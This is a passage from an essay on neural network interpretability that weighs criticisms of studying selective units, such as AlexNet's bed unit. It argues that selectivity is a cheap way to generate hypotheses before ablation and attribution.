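The strong version is an improvement, particularly because it predicts worse performance on specific images instead of lower overall accuracy. But its prediction can fail for units that the network does use, for example if each curve unit has a duplicate. Leavitt and Morcos say that the two experiments separate necessity from sufficiency, but both experiments only remove something from a trained network, so neither can test sufficiency.

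Someone who studies selective units can accept most of these criticisms. Understanding a unit means knowing what activates it and what it changes, which is possible even if the unit matters little overall. For example, AlexNet's bed unit hardly affects overall accuracy, but it helps explain how the network recognises youth hostels.

This defence works only for units that have some effect on the network's output. If a unit responds perfectly to beds but affects no output, you know what it responds to, but it has no role to understand. Accepting this defence also means giving up the hope that a few clear units will explain the whole network, which was part of their appeal.

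Selectivity is also an easy way to generate hypotheses about which units matter. Suppose a network has 10,000 units, of which 100 affect how it handles beds. If you test the 50 units most selective for beds and 10 of them matter, 80% of your guesses were wrong. But 50 units picked at random would include only 0.5 units that matter on average, so selectivity made the search 20 times as efficient. The search still missed 90 of the 100 units, so you couldn't conclude that the network handles beds with just those 10.

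Leavitt and Morcos don't object to this use. They call intuition essential and say that an interpretability method can supply a hypothesis for other methods to test. Researchers can first check whether the unit responds to near misses, such as "coffin", which takes only one run of the network per input and rules out some wrong labels. They can then reserve ablation with matched controls for the units that pass.

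Attribution also produces a shortlist in a few runs, and is the more direct method if the aim is only to find influential units. The advantage of selectivity is that it provides a guess about what each listed unit is for.
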